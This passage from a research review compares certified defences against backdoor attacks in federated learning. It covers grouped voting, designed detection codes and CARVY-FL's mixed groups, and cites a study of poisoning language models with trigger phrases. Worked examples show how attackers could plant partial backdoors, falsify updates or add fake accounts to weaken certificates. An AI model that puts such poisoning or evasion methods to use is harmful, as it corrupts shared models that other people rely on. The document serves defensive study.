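The most restrictive assumption is that the data are class-disjoint. The server can then identify clear data types, and random groups have large gaps in class coverage. When each user has its own mix of many classes, as with Dirichlet sampling, there may be no natural clusters, and random groups already cover more of the classes. Nakada and colleagues leave class imbalance to future work, along with cases where users hold the same classes but their inputs look different.

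A possible extension skips the types and applies anticlustering directly to the compressed updates, maximising the distances between members of the same group. Baumann and colleagues' algorithm can divide millions of objects in seconds to minutes, so the number of users would not be an obstacle. It is an open question whether groups formed this way would produce larger vote margins.

### Related grouping methods

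Mixing dissimilar users in each group predates CARVY-FL. *Heterogeneous Federated Learning via Grouped Sequential-to-Parallel Training* (2022) clusters users by their class distributions and builds each group from one randomly chosen user per cluster. All clusters must be the same size, which avoids leftover groups with only one type but may force dissimilar users into the same cluster. The server needs the users' class distributions, whereas CARVY-FL infers types from updates. The method is meant to improve training on uneven data and has no certified vote.

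*FedLECC* (2026) also clusters users by class distribution, but it trains a single global model, so there is no vote to certify. It selects users from different clusters to keep the model from specialising in one kind of data.

Certified voting has developed separately, and Fang and colleagues still used hashed IDs to form groups in 2025. CARVY-FL appears to be the only method from 2025 or 2026 that groups users by their data and keeps a certified vote.

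## What the experiments on uneven data show

The loss from simple grouping on uneven data depends mainly on whether some models have no training examples of a class. Disjoint and random groups have kept most of their certified accuracy when every model was trained on at least a few examples of each class. If many models have no examples of some classes, as with class-disjoint data, the vote can stay accurate but lose more than half of its certified protection. Mixing users by data type recovered most of this loss in the one study that tried it. Designed codes also did better than simple groups, but the evidence comes from 12 users and one kind of attack.

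### Moderately uneven data and 1,000 users

The earliest large tests come from the two papers that introduced random and disjoint groups of users. In 2021, Cao and colleagues split 1,000 users into ten sets of 100, one set for each digit, and divided the 60,000 MNIST training images among them. Each image went to the set for its own digit with probability q, and otherwise to one of the other nine sets at random. A random user in that set then received it.

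Each user has about 60 images. The table shows how many of them are of the user's main digit, and how many images a group has of a digit that is not the main digit of any of its users. All figures are calculated averages.

| q | User's images of the main digit | User's images of each other digit | Group of two: images of a digit that is nobody's main digit | Group of ten: the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
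| 0.1 (even) | 6 | 6 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The 2022 experiments give the clearest measure of how much moderate unevenness reduces certified accuracy. With 500 disjoint groups of about two users and 100 attackers, Cao and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 81% when they spread the examples evenly. At q = 0.5, with the same number of users, groups and attackers, the highest figure was 74%. A certificate against 100 attackers requires a lead of at least 200 votes out of 500, so about three quarters of the test images still had a lead that large.

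Cao and colleagues reported 88% certified accuracy in 2021 with 20 attackers and random groups of ten users, but it is unclear how unevenly the data was distributed. Their introduction gives this figure for evenly distributed examples, while their experiments use an unevenness level of q = 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

As q rose from 0.5 to 0.9, certified accuracy fell, but it was still 83% with ten attackers. That is high for users who each have about 90% of their images from one digit. About 35% of random groups of ten have no user whose main digit is, say, 7, so the models trained on those groups see only six or seven images of a 7. But certifying an image against ten attackers requires about 71% of the 500 sampled models to agree on it, so some of the models with that few images of a digit must also have recognised it.

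In 2022, Cao and colleagues also ran real attacks at q = 0.5, with 200 groups. With few or no attackers, a single shared model was generally at least as accurate as the vote, and the backdoor succeeded less often against it. The vote did better than the single model when there were more attackers. A single model's certificate is zero once there is one attacker, so certificates favour the vote at a lower number of attackers than real attacks do.

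### One owner per model

SafeNet has the least data per model because each data owner trains a separate one. Chaudhari and colleagues split four datasets using a Dirichlet distribution with alpha = 10, and split EMNIST by the person who wrote each character. The task on the Adult dataset is to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Dataset | Owners | One owner's model | Vote of all models | Gain (points) |
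|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 80.1% | 89.5% | 9.4 |
| Adult | 20 | 77.3% | 81.4% | 4.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 71.7% | 83.3% | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 54.0% | 62.8% | 8.7 |
| EMNIST | 100 | 54.1% | 79.2% | 25.1 |

These accuracies were measured without an attack. On every dataset, voting was more accurate than one owner working alone. This comparison does not measure how much accuracy voting loses relative to a model trained on everybody's data, which is the loss that matters when owners decide whether to collaborate this way.

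Chaudhari and colleagues also tested attacks through up to nine of the 20 owners, the most that a unanimous vote can withstand. They report that SafeNet greatly reduced backdoor success and kept its benefits in many non-IID settings. They consider alpha = 10 realistic and alpha = 0.1 extreme, so the figures in the table come from the milder end of their range.

### Designed codes with 12 users

Qiao and colleagues ran the only test of designed codes on uneven data, in 2021. They divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 among 12 users, either evenly or with alpha values of 10, 1 and 0.1. One to three attackers each poisoned 5% of their own data (about 250 images each on MNIST) with a random 3-by-3-pixel trigger and a random target class. They tampered only with data and did not scale up their updates.

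The comparison covered six ways of forming groups:

- two partitions into disjoint groups, with a majority vote
- the designed code with 15 models and four users per model, with the decoder
- the designed code with six models and six users per model, with the decoder
- random groups of four and of six users, each with both the vote and the decoder

Qiao and colleagues measured accuracy under attack (the share of test images that the whole system still labels correctly) and averaged it over five runs. They plotted the results as curves and described the main patterns in the text.

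Disjoint groups generally had the lowest accuracy on clean data, and the gap widened as the data became more uneven. The decoder slightly lowered the clean accuracy of the other schemes because it sometimes wrongly flagged an ordinary image as an attack. These schemes were still more accurate than disjoint groups, which supports the argument that each model should learn from more users.

Random groups with a majority vote did poorly when each model used a large share of the data. This would also happen with evenly distributed data, because groups of six are too large for the vote to withstand one attacker, and groups of four are too large for it to withstand two attackers.

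The decoder made random groups more robust, but they remained weaker than the designed codes. The gap was widest with six users per model, because random groups of that size are more likely to leave no model clean. In the six-model code, two attackers always leave at least one model clean. If the server instead draws six random groups of six users, a given pair of attackers reaches all six models about 21% of the time, and then no decoder can recover the right answer. With 15 random groups of four, three attackers reach every model only about 1% of the time.

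The 15-model code was designed for four attackers and was effective against one to three. The six-model code was designed for two but reliably stopped only one, as Qiao and colleagues had predicted would happen when clean models make mistakes.

These tests favoured the decoder, because it assumed between zero and three attackers, exactly the range tested. The codes beat disjoint and random groups, but the results don't show how much of the accuracy lost to grouping they recover, because the comparison lacked a single model trained on all 12 users' data.

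### Tracking attackers on even data

Qiao and colleagues tested whether a code could identify the attackers among 16 users, but only on even data. They compared a code for one attacker, in which each model learns from at least 11 users, with a code for two, in which each learns from at least four. The table gives the average numbers of attackers identified and honest users accused over ten runs.

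| Dataset | Attackers | Code for one: identified | Code for one: wrongly accused | Code for two: identified | Code for two: wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.72 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.36 | 0.36 |

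Both codes worked almost perfectly on MNIST up to the number of attackers they were designed for. When the code designed for one attacker was used against two or three, the decoder still flagged one user on average, usually an honest one. This is probably because two attackers together corrupt a set of models that matches some third user's column in the code matrix. The decoder selects the explanation with the fewest attackers, so it flags that user instead.

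On CIFAR-10, the code for two attackers wrongly flagged 0.38 honest users on average when there was only one attacker. The code for one attacker did much better in that case, probably because its models were trained on more users' data and made fewer mistakes. The 12-user schemes were close to random guessing, identifying an average of 0.2 to 0.5 attackers and wrongly flagging about one honest user.

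### Class-disjoint data

The most recent experiments, from 2026, use the hardest case. Nakada and colleagues gave each of their 100 users 50, 100, 200 or 500 training images from only two classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They compared hashed groups, mixed groups and groups of similar users, running each test with ten random seeds. Each method produced 20 groups, except when the clustering used to form mixed groups failed.

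With 50 MNIST images per user and no attackers, hashed groups classified 89.7% of test images correctly and mixed groups 90.2%. On this measure, ignoring data types costs half a percentage point. The certificates differ much more:

| Certified accuracy stays above | Attackers, hashed groups | Attackers, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 3 | 9 |
| 40% | 4 | 9 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 |

Nakada and colleagues summarise this as nearly twice as many attackers. In the table, the ratio ranges from 1.8 to 3, depending on how much certified accuracy the defender wants to keep.

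This fits the earlier calculation for groups of five. About two thirds of the models are trained on examples of a given digit, which is usually enough to win the vote, but only narrowly. The pattern was the same with 100, 200 and 500 images per user, so giving every user more images did not help hashed groups catch up.

Results also varied less with mixed groups, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, against about ten for hashed groups with four attackers. The number of groups explains much of why Cao and colleagues found little variation in their 50-seed test. They had 500 groups and 100 users with a given main digit. If the hash scatters users at random, the number of groups containing at least one of those users varies by about three between draws, or 0.5% of the votes. With 20 users of a type and 20 groups, it varies by about 1.4, or 7% of the votes.

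The data also differ. In the 2022 experiment, a group without a main holder of a digit still had a few images of that digit, but it has none when the data are class-disjoint. Cao and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 with 100 users and 20 groups, the same proportions as in the 2026 study, but their 50-seed test covered only MNIST with 500 groups.

On Fashion-MNIST, Nakada and colleagues again found that mixed groups tolerated about twice as many attackers as hashed groups. But with 50 and 500 images per user, the results for mixed groups varied more between runs, with standard deviations of up to 15.0 and 13.3 points, compared with 8.5 and 9.0 for hashed groups. In both cases, one of the ten runs failed because the server partly merged the data types. If the other nine runs agreed closely, a standard deviation of 15 means that the failed run was nearly 50 points below them at its worst. Even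 the failed runs had higher certified accuracy than hashed groups at every number of attackers. But a defender trains the system only once, so they would care about a one-in-ten chance of a much weaker certificate.

### When mixing makes a difference

Nakada and colleagues also varied the number of groups, with 500 images per user. They summarised each setting by the area under its certified accuracy curve, which adds up certified accuracy over increasing numbers of attackers, so higher is better. The figures are averages of six runs for hashed groups and three for mixed groups, rounded here to whole numbers.

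| Groups | Average users per group | MNIST, hashed | MNIST, mixed | Fashion-MNIST, hashed | Fashion-MNIST, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 221 | 230 | 167 | 189 |
| 10 | 10 | 335 | 419 | 255 | 341 |
| 20 | 5 | 413 | 853 | 301 | 686 |
| 25 | 4 | 372 | 706 | 276 | 550 |
| 50 | 2 | 245 | 220 | 207 | 116 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 95 | 28 | 73 | 21 |

The average number of attackers covered per test image is the area divided by 100, minus roughly one half. Images that the vote misclassifies count as zero. With 20 groups on MNIST, the certificate covers an average of about eight attackers for mixed groups and 3.6 for hashed groups, out of a possible maximum of about nine. On Fashion-MNIST, the averages are between six and seven for mixed groups and below three for hashed groups.

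Mixing makes little difference with 20 users per group, because almost every random group of that size already includes all five types. It raises the MNIST area by only 4% at that size, compared with 25% for groups of ten, and more than doubles it for groups of five. A defender who expects one or two attackers could therefore use a few large random groups and lose little, even on class-disjoint data. Mixing matters when the defender needs many small groups to withstand more attackers.

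Using 20 groups did not put hashed groups at a disadvantage. Their area also peaked at 20 on both datasets, although on MNIST it stayed between 372 and 413 with 12 to 25 groups. For mixed groups, 20 was clearly best, as expected from the design when each type has 20 users. Groups of similar users had an area of only about 12 on either dataset with 20 groups.

With 50 and 80 groups, the ranking reverses, and hashed groups have the larger area on both datasets. Nakada and colleagues do not explain this, but the measure may be part of the reason. Mixing spreads each class evenly over too few groups, so most margins are close to zero. Hashing assigns users at random, which gives some classes more groups than others, so a few classes have a comfortable margin while the rest lose the vote. Every lost vote counts as zero, however large the loss, so the uneven result scores higher even though it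 would be of little use to someone who needs all ten classes.

### Success of real backdoor attacks

The claim that CARVY-FL is about 11% more robust against real attacks is also based on an area. Nakada and colleagues planted a backdoor with target class 0, scaled up the attackers' updates, and recorded the attack success rate as the number of attackers increased. They then measured the area above that curve, which is larger when fewer attacks succeed. Each user had 500 training images.

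| Grouping | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups | 877 | 845 |
| Hashed groups | 789 | 735 |
| Groups of similar users | 361 | 213 |

The area for mixed groups is 11.1% larger than for hashed groups on MNIST and 14.9% larger on Fashion-MNIST. The reduction in attack success rate varied with the number of attackers. With six attackers, mixing reduced the rate by about 15% on MNIST and 10% on Fashion-MNIST. With eight, the reductions were about 50% and 40%.

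With 10 or 11 attackers, the backdoor sometimes succeeded more often against mixed groups than against hashed groups, partly because of how Nakada and colleagues placed the attackers. They spread the attackers over as many mixed groups as possible, so 10 attackers controlled 10 of the 20 groups. The hash function placed the attackers in the hashed groups, where 10 attackers reached 8.7 groups on average. The attackers' target was also class 0, which is the worst case for a defender who breaks ties by the smallest index, because a 10–10 tie goes to class 0.

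The comparison is therefore unfavorable to mixed groups, and the 11% probably understates their advantage when attackers cannot choose their groups. The comparison tests only one trigger, one target and one way of scaling updates, so the certificates are stronger evidence for mixing than these success rates are.

### Why the results differ

The five studies vary almost everything at once.

| Study | Users and models | Unevenness | Measure | Main result |
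|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2021 | 1,000 users, 500 random groups of ten | q up to 0.9 | Certified accuracy | 83% with 10 attackers at q = 0.9 |
| Cao and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 users, 500 disjoint groups of about two | q = 0.1 and 0.5 | Certified accuracy | 81% (even) and 74% (q = 0.5) with 100 attackers |
| Qiao and colleagues, 2021 | 12 users, four or six per model in the designed codes | Even, and alpha = 10, 1 and 0.1 | Accuracy under one attack, five runs | Designed codes beat disjoint and random groups |
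| Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022 | 10 to 100 owners, one per model | Mostly alpha = 10 | Accuracy without an attack | Voting adds 4 to 25 points to one owner's model |
| Nakada and colleagues, 2026 | 100 users, 20 disjoint groups of about five | Class-disjoint | Certified accuracy, ten runs | Above 80% with up to 5 attackers (mixed) or 2 (hashed) |

Simple groups worked better with the q = 0.9 users than with the class-disjoint users, even though a single digit makes up 90% of each q = 0.9 user's images and only 50% of each class-disjoint user's. This is because the other 10% of the images are enough that ten q = 0.9 users together nearly always have at least one image of every digit. About a third of random groups of five class-disjoint users have no images of a given digit, however many images each user holds.

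Group size also mattered. The high certified accuracy at q = 0.9 came from groups of ten, while the groups of two that withstood 100 attackers in 2022 had only moderately uneven data. The two results come from different systems, and neither paper reports a test that combines them. At q = 0.9, a group of two would average about 1.3 images of a digit that is neither user's main digit, and roughly a quarter of such groups would have none.

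The studies also seem to disagree about whether simple grouping lowers ordinary accuracy. Qiao and colleagues found a clear loss with disjoint groups, while Nakada and colleagues found almost none. The difference probably comes from the share of models that have seen each class. In the 100-user experiment, 13 or 14 of the 20 hashed groups typically include someone with a given digit, so the right answer usually wins. With 12 users, disjoint groups can have at most two members each if the vote is to withstand two attackers. If two users hold nearly all the examples of a class, at most two of the six resulting models learn it well, and the other four can outvote them.

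### Untested comparisons

None of the five studies compares designed codes with groups mixed by data type. Qiao and colleagues tested codes with 12 users, whose data was split by a Dirichlet distribution, and Nakada and colleagues tested mixing with 100 users on class-disjoint data. The first study's main results measure accuracy under one particular attack, and the second's measure certified accuracy.

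The 100-user setting would suit a direct comparison between mixed groups and a code designed for the same number of attackers. Mixed groups give 20 models, each trained on five users' data, and tolerate up to nine attackers. The code could divide the users into 11 blocks and train a model on every pair of blocks, giving 55 models, each trained on about 18 users' data. Only about 1% of these models would lack a given data type, even if the server knew nothing about the types.

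The code would thus give each model more than three times as many users, but its nominal limit of nine attackers would hold only if clean models never made mistakes. Nine attackers in different blocks leave one clean model out of 55, and the decoder would have to rely on that model alone. Five attackers leave 15 clean models, which may be enough to outweigh ordinary errors. Only an experiment could show whether such a code would stop more attackers in practice than the nine that mixed groups can certify at best.

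None of the five studies tested mixing on Dirichlet data or at q = 0.5, where random groups already work fairly well and mixing may help less. The strongest results for mixing come from two datasets of small greyscale images.

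## What each guarantee assumes about the attacker

A majority vote's guarantee holds whatever an attacker does to the models they reach. Qiao and colleagues' codes let each model learn from more users than a vote allows, but their guarantee holds only if backdoors behave predictably. Mixed groups still use a majority vote, but the server forms the groups from information that malicious users can falsify.

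### Independence and determinism

Qiao and colleagues make two assumptions about backdoors. The first, independence, is that honest users' data don't affect whether a model learns a backdoor. If a model trained on all users' data learns it, so does a model trained on data from any subset of users that includes the attacker. The second, determinism, is that every corrupted model gives the same wrong label to the same image with the same trigger.

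The exact decoder relies on both assumptions when it searches for a set of attackers that could have produced the models' outputs. With only two classes, independence alone is enough because there is only one wrong label.

Cao and colleagues' voting proof holds without either assumption because it already covers the worst case for every model an attacker reaches. If a backdoor fails in one of those models, the attack does less harm than the proof allows for.

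Both assumptions are plausible if each user submits its data once and the same poisoned examples go into several models. They are harder to justify in federated learning, where a user in two groups takes part in two training runs and can behave differently in each, so independence depends on the attacker's choices. Qiao and colleagues' framework allows users to contribute either data or gradients, but the attackers in their experiments poisoned only data.

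### A backdoor that takes hold in only one model

In the three-model code, model 1 trains on pairs A and B, model 2 on A and C, and model 3 on B and C. Qiao and colleagues do not discuss what happens if a backdoor works in only one of the two models an attacker reaches, but this can be worked out from their definitions.

Suppose an attacker in pair A has chosen "0" as the target, and the image is a 7 with the trigger on it. The table compares a complete backdoor, a partial one, and a different attack on an image of a 0.

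| Situation | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Exact decoder | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of a 7, attacker in A, backdoor in models 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 (right) | 0 (wrong) |
| Image of a 7, attacker in A, backdoor in model 1 only | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 (wrong) | 7 (right) |
| Image of a 0, attacker in C with target "7", backdoor in models 2 and 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 (right) | 7 (wrong) |

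The partial backdoor and the attack from pair C produce identical outputs, so no rule that uses only these outputs can be right in both cases. The exact decoder assumes independence, which rules out the partial backdoor, and returns "0", so the attacker does better with a partial backdoor than with one that works everywhere.

When determinism fails, the answer can also be impossible to recover. If model 1 outputs "0", model 2 outputs "3" and model 3 outputs "7", any of the three labels could be the true one, because a single attacker could have caused the other two. A vote among these models is also tied. If the server had instead trained one model on each pair, the attacker would have reached only one model, and the other two would have outvoted it.

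### What the decoder's success rate can fix

The probabilistic decoder does allow for backdoors that fail, through its success rate S, which Qiao and colleagues set to 0.99.

With the settings from the earlier three-model example, the decoder chooses the minority label on a two-to-one split, so the outputs 0, 7, 7 still lead to the wrong answer. It treats a partial backdoor as unlikely because it assigns each failure only a 1% chance.

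If the server sets S below about 0.78, the decoder returns "7", but it also returns the majority label on every two-to-one split, so a complete backdoor succeeds. In this code, changing S only changes which of the two attacks succeeds.

Larger codes have the same weakness in a milder form. In the six-model code, an attacker in block A reaches the AB, AC and AD models. If the backdoor works only in AB, five models output the true label and one outputs the target. Two attackers in blocks C and D would produce the same outputs if the true and target labels were swapped.

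With Qiao and colleagues' test settings and models that misclassify 10% of clean images, the decoder gives the true label a probability of about 62% and returns it. With models that misclassify 2%, it gives the attacker's label a probability of about 66% and returns that. When the models are more accurate, the decoder is less likely to treat a single odd output as an ordinary mistake, so it infers two attackers who do not exist. A majority vote would return the true label in both cases, by five votes to one.

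The formula also assumes that models fail randomly and independently of one another. An attacker who can influence which models learn the backdoor violates this assumption at any value of S.

### Codes that need neither assumption

Codes can still use more data than a vote without assuming anything about how backdoors behave, provided that clean models are always right and the server designs the code for twice as many attackers as it expects. Qiao and colleagues do not make this argument, but it relies only on their definition of a detection code.

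The six-model code is designed for two attackers. If there is only one, the server returns the label for which a single user could have influenced every model that disagrees. An attacker in block A can make AB, AC and AD output anything, but BC, BD and CD still output the true label. No other label qualifies, because BC, BD and CD would all disagree with it and no user belongs to all three.

In general, a wrong label can qualify only if every model's training included at least one real attacker or one user from an equally small set of falsely suspected users. A code that detects 2k attackers rules this out when there are at most k real attackers. Similarly, an ordinary error-correcting code that detects any 2k errors can correct any k.

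The table shows the share of the 12 users whose data each model trains on. The figures for codes are for the three-, six- and 15-model codes already described, and codes with more models could reach higher shares.

| Attackers | Vote, disjoint groups | Vote, overlapping groups | Code, any behaviour by corrupted models | Code, independence and determinism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 42% | 50% | 67% |
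| 2 | 17% | 25% | 33% | 50% |

For two attackers, if the two assumptions hold, codes allow twice the share that overlapping groups do. If the assumptions do not hold, codes allow a third more.

The assumption that clean models never make mistakes is still a serious requirement. If the CD model also outputs the attacker's label by accident, only BC and BD disagree with that label. A user in block B could have influenced both, so the server returns the wrong answer. The vote certificate does not need this assumption, because it starts from the honest models' actual votes.

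### Whether honest data dilute a backdoor

Independence could fail even if the attacker wants the backdoor to work everywhere. The backdoor might survive in some groups and disappear in others if enough honest data can remove it.

In the largest study of this question, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave larger models more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

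250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Using 100 documents did not install the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues also continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In later fine-tuning of a different model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

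This supports independence for ordinary data poisoning. An attacker contributes the same number of poisoned examples to every model it reaches, and only the amount of honest data changes. If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, one that survives training on everyone's data should also survive in a smaller group. If it depends on their share of the data, a smaller group is even easier to corrupt, because its poisoned share is higher.

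However, the study's setup differs greatly from image classifiers trained by groups of users. Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean text at random in one central dataset, with no averaging of users' updates and no users missing whole classes. They say they tested a narrow subset of backdoors, and Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Their attacker also wanted the backdoor to work in every model, and the results don't rule out an attacker planting one in only some models.

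Their additional tests suggest ways a backdoor could become partial by accident. A threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and small differences between training runs could matter near it. Backdoors slowly weakened after at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text, at a rate that varied with how the poison had entered the training data. Models needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when many were packed into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that both the number of poisoned examples and the number of successive training steps containing poison matter.

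Qiao and colleagues' experiments avoided the problem of packed batches. Each batch held only one user's data, so the proportion of poisoned images in an attacker's batches did not depend on the size of the group.

Results on small images are closer to the setting of these defences. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoor success rates from 96.7% to 100% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, for every type of classifier tested. If three corrupted models each respond to the trigger on at least 96.7% of images, all three respond on at least 90%. On the remaining images, the decoder could receive a partial pattern, in which only some of the corrupted models respond. The classifiers in that paper were trained on centrally held data, with up to 20% of it poisoned.

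*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoors in a model that answers questions about images succeeded less often as the share of poisoned examples fell. Three kinds of backdoor failed completely at 0.1%. The number of poisoned examples fell along with the share, so these tests don't show which one mattered.

Either kind of threshold is less of a problem for codes than it might seem. Qiao and colleagues' attackers poisoned 5% of their own data, so if users contributed equal amounts, about 0.8% of the images were poisoned in a six-user model and 1.25% in a four-user model. Every model within a code trains on the same number of users, so the backdoor should take hold in nearly all the models an attacker reaches or in hardly any, unless some users hold much more data than others.

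Qiao and colleagues' tracking results fit this. On evenly divided MNIST data, the code for one attacker identified that attacker every time, which would be very unlikely if the backdoor often failed in some of the models. They do not report how often the backdoor took hold in each model when the data were uneven.

### What k counts

In the vote proofs, the attacker limit k counts every malicious user, but in Qiao and colleagues' code-based framework it counts only those who share a trigger. Users who sabotage training as a whole affect all inputs, so in that framework they would have to count towards k for every trigger.

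The certificate can understate how many attackers the vote withstands. Suppose 15 attackers are in 15 different groups out of 20, and each plants a backdoor with its own trigger. Any one trigger affects a single vote, and the other 19 models can still be right. But no certificate for 20 disjoint groups covers 15 attackers, because the proof has to account for all of them interfering with the same input.

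A server cannot assume that attackers who have no contact with one another will use different triggers. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes how malware could give many infected phones the same goal without the phones communicating. The attack it tests reduces the overall accuracy of a single shared model, but malware could just as well give every infected phone the same trigger.

Mouri and colleagues also cite earlier estimates that a successful attack usually requires control of about 20% of users. If 20% of users were attackers, disjoint groups could average at most 2.5 users for the vote to withstand them, even if every honest model were right. Random groups could have up to three users. Groups this small are the most likely to lack whole classes when data are uneven. Mixed groups of five can withstand nine attackers among 100 users.

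Fake accounts make any chosen k uncertain. The proof by Cao and colleagues covers both fake and compromised users as long as their total stays within the limit, but it cannot enforce that limit. Fixed user IDs stop an account from changing groups, but they do not stop an attacker from opening more accounts. If accounts are assigned at random, it would take about 14 to reach half of 20 groups on average, and about 350 to reach half of 500.

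The six-model code has a lower threshold, since accounts in three of its four blocks reach all six models. But several fake accounts in the same block count as only one attacker, because they reach the same models.

Mouri and colleagues note that checks on users' identities may expose fake phones. They contrast networks of millions of devices with collaborations between tens or hundreds of organisations, such as hospitals, each of which an attacker would have to break into separately. A limit on k is easier to justify for organisations. CARVY-FL, which requires everyone to take part in every round, and codes for a dozen users also suit such collaborations better.

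### Influence over the groups in CARVY-FL

CARVY-FL infers each user's data type from their first update. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may falsify this update to change the type the server assigns them, which they call a disadvantage compared with random grouping.

The certificate already assumes the worst placement of attackers, so an attacker gains nothing extra by moving itself into a particular group. However, a false update can also move honest users, because the server clusters all the updates together and the largest cluster sets the number of groups. With hashed IDs, each user's group depends only on that user's ID.

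The certificate assumes that the groups are fixed. If false updates cause the server to form different groups, honest users may train models that the certificate does not cover, and the margin can shrink by more than two votes per attacker.

An example with the usual 100 users shows how large the effect could be. Suppose four of the 20 users who hold 6s and 7s are attackers, and the server wrongly clusters them with the users who hold 0s and 1s. The 6s-and-7s cluster then has 16 users, the 0s-and-1s cluster has 24, and the other three have 20 each, so the server forms 24 groups instead of 20. In the worst case, the groups vote on an image of a 7 as follows:

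| Groups | Composition | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | An honest user with 6s and 7s, no attacker | 7 |
| 4 | An honest user with 6s and 7s, and an attacker | 1 |
| 4 | Honest users of the other four types | 1 |
| 4 | One honest user with 0s and 1s | 1 |

The vote is tied at 12–12, and "1" wins because ties go to the smaller digit. With the original groups, the certificate would have covered nine attackers.

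The calculation assumes that the clustering step accepts the false updates, that all the wrong votes agree, and that all four attackers land in groups that include an honest user with 6s and 7s. This placement has about a 17% chance when the server shuffles each cluster. With average placement, the attack would need five attackers. Keeping 20 groups and spreading the extra users among them would help only slightly, because five attackers could still force a tie in the worst case.

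Nakada and colleagues say their attack tests only partly address the placement of attackers, and they report no test in which attackers falsified their first updates. Mixed groups still did better than hashed groups when clustering failed by accident, but an attacker could try to cause a more damaging failure.

The certificate would cover the whole system if the server learned the data types from a source attackers could not influence, such as official records of which hospitals treat which conditions. It would also cover the whole system if the server fixed the groups before any user turned malicious and never changed them.

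## The price of many models, and the single-model alternative

All the schemes so far replace one shared model with several. This adds computation, and no model learns from all the users. The alternative is to train one model on everybody's data and try to keep malicious updates from influencing it.

### Training and prediction costs

The table compares the costs, with n users, M models and r users per model.

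| Scheme | Models to train | Models each user joins | Models to query per prediction | Example (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Disjoint groups | M | 1 | M | 1,000 users: 500, 1, 500 |
| Random groups | M | rM/n on average | M | 1,000 users, ten per model: 500, 5, 500 |
| One user per model (SafeNet) | n | 1 | Up to n | 20 owners: 20, 1, up to 20 |
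| Groups mixed by data type (CARVY-FL) | M | 1, after a first round for clustering | M | 100 users: 20, 1, 20 |
| Designed code | M | rM/n on average | M | 12 users, six per model: 6, 3, 6 |

Training many models doesn't have to mean more work for users than training one, because a user's work is proportional to the number of rounds it takes part in. Cao and colleagues compared two setups. In the first, a single model was trained for 1,000 rounds, with a tenth of the users in each round. In the second, 500 disjoint groups each trained a model for 100 rounds, with every user in the group taking part in every round. In both setups, a user takes part in 100 rounds on average, and the server receives 100,000 updates in total.

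With 100 attackers among 1,000 users and moderately uneven MNIST data (q = 0.5), the disjoint groups reached a certified accuracy of 73% after 100 rounds of training. Longer training raised it to only 74%. The group models converged in fewer than 100 rounds, while the single model needed about 1,000, because each group model only has to fit a few users' data.

This result comes from groups of about two users. Larger groups may need more rounds because they have more data to fit. Groups whose members share no classes may also need more rounds because of client drift.

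Overlapping groups require more training because each user helps train several models. For the smartphone-sensor data from 30 people, Cao and colleagues needed 500 random groups of two to get useful certificates. Each person then helps train about 33 models, compared with one in the disjoint scheme.

The overhead of prediction is harder to avoid, because the server has to store all M models and query each one for every input. Cao and colleagues consider this manageable because 500 models are enough for high certified accuracy, compression can shrink the models, and the models can run in parallel. Running them in parallel shortens the wait, but the total computation is still M times that of a single model. Unlike training, this computation also continues for as long as people use the system.

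Storing and running M models instead of one hardly matters for small digit classifiers. It matters more on phones, where federated learning often delivers the finished model. Each phone would have to store and run all M models or send its input to a server, and sending the input gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

Qiao and colleagues suggest using models that need less computation, or sharing part of the computation between models. Chaudhari and colleagues tested the second idea in SafeNet. All owners start from the same pre-trained network and retrain only its last layer, so the servers run the shared layers once per input and then run each owner's last layer. With ten owners on Fashion-MNIST, a prediction took 1.62 times as long as with a single model, compared with about eight times without sharing. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, the extra time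 was smaller than the normal variation between measurements.

On CIFAR-10, the vote reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 65% for a network fine-tuned on everybody's data. The method is safe only if nobody has tampered with the pre-trained network, because a backdoor in the shared layers could affect every vote.

### How codes grow with the number of users

The cost of a designed code depends on whether the defender fixes the number of attackers and users per model, or fixes them as shares of all users. Qiao and colleagues give three results:

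- If the number of attackers and each model's share of the users stay the same, the number of models does not depend on how many users there are. Six models can handle two attackers and train on half of the users each, whether there are 12 users or 12,000.
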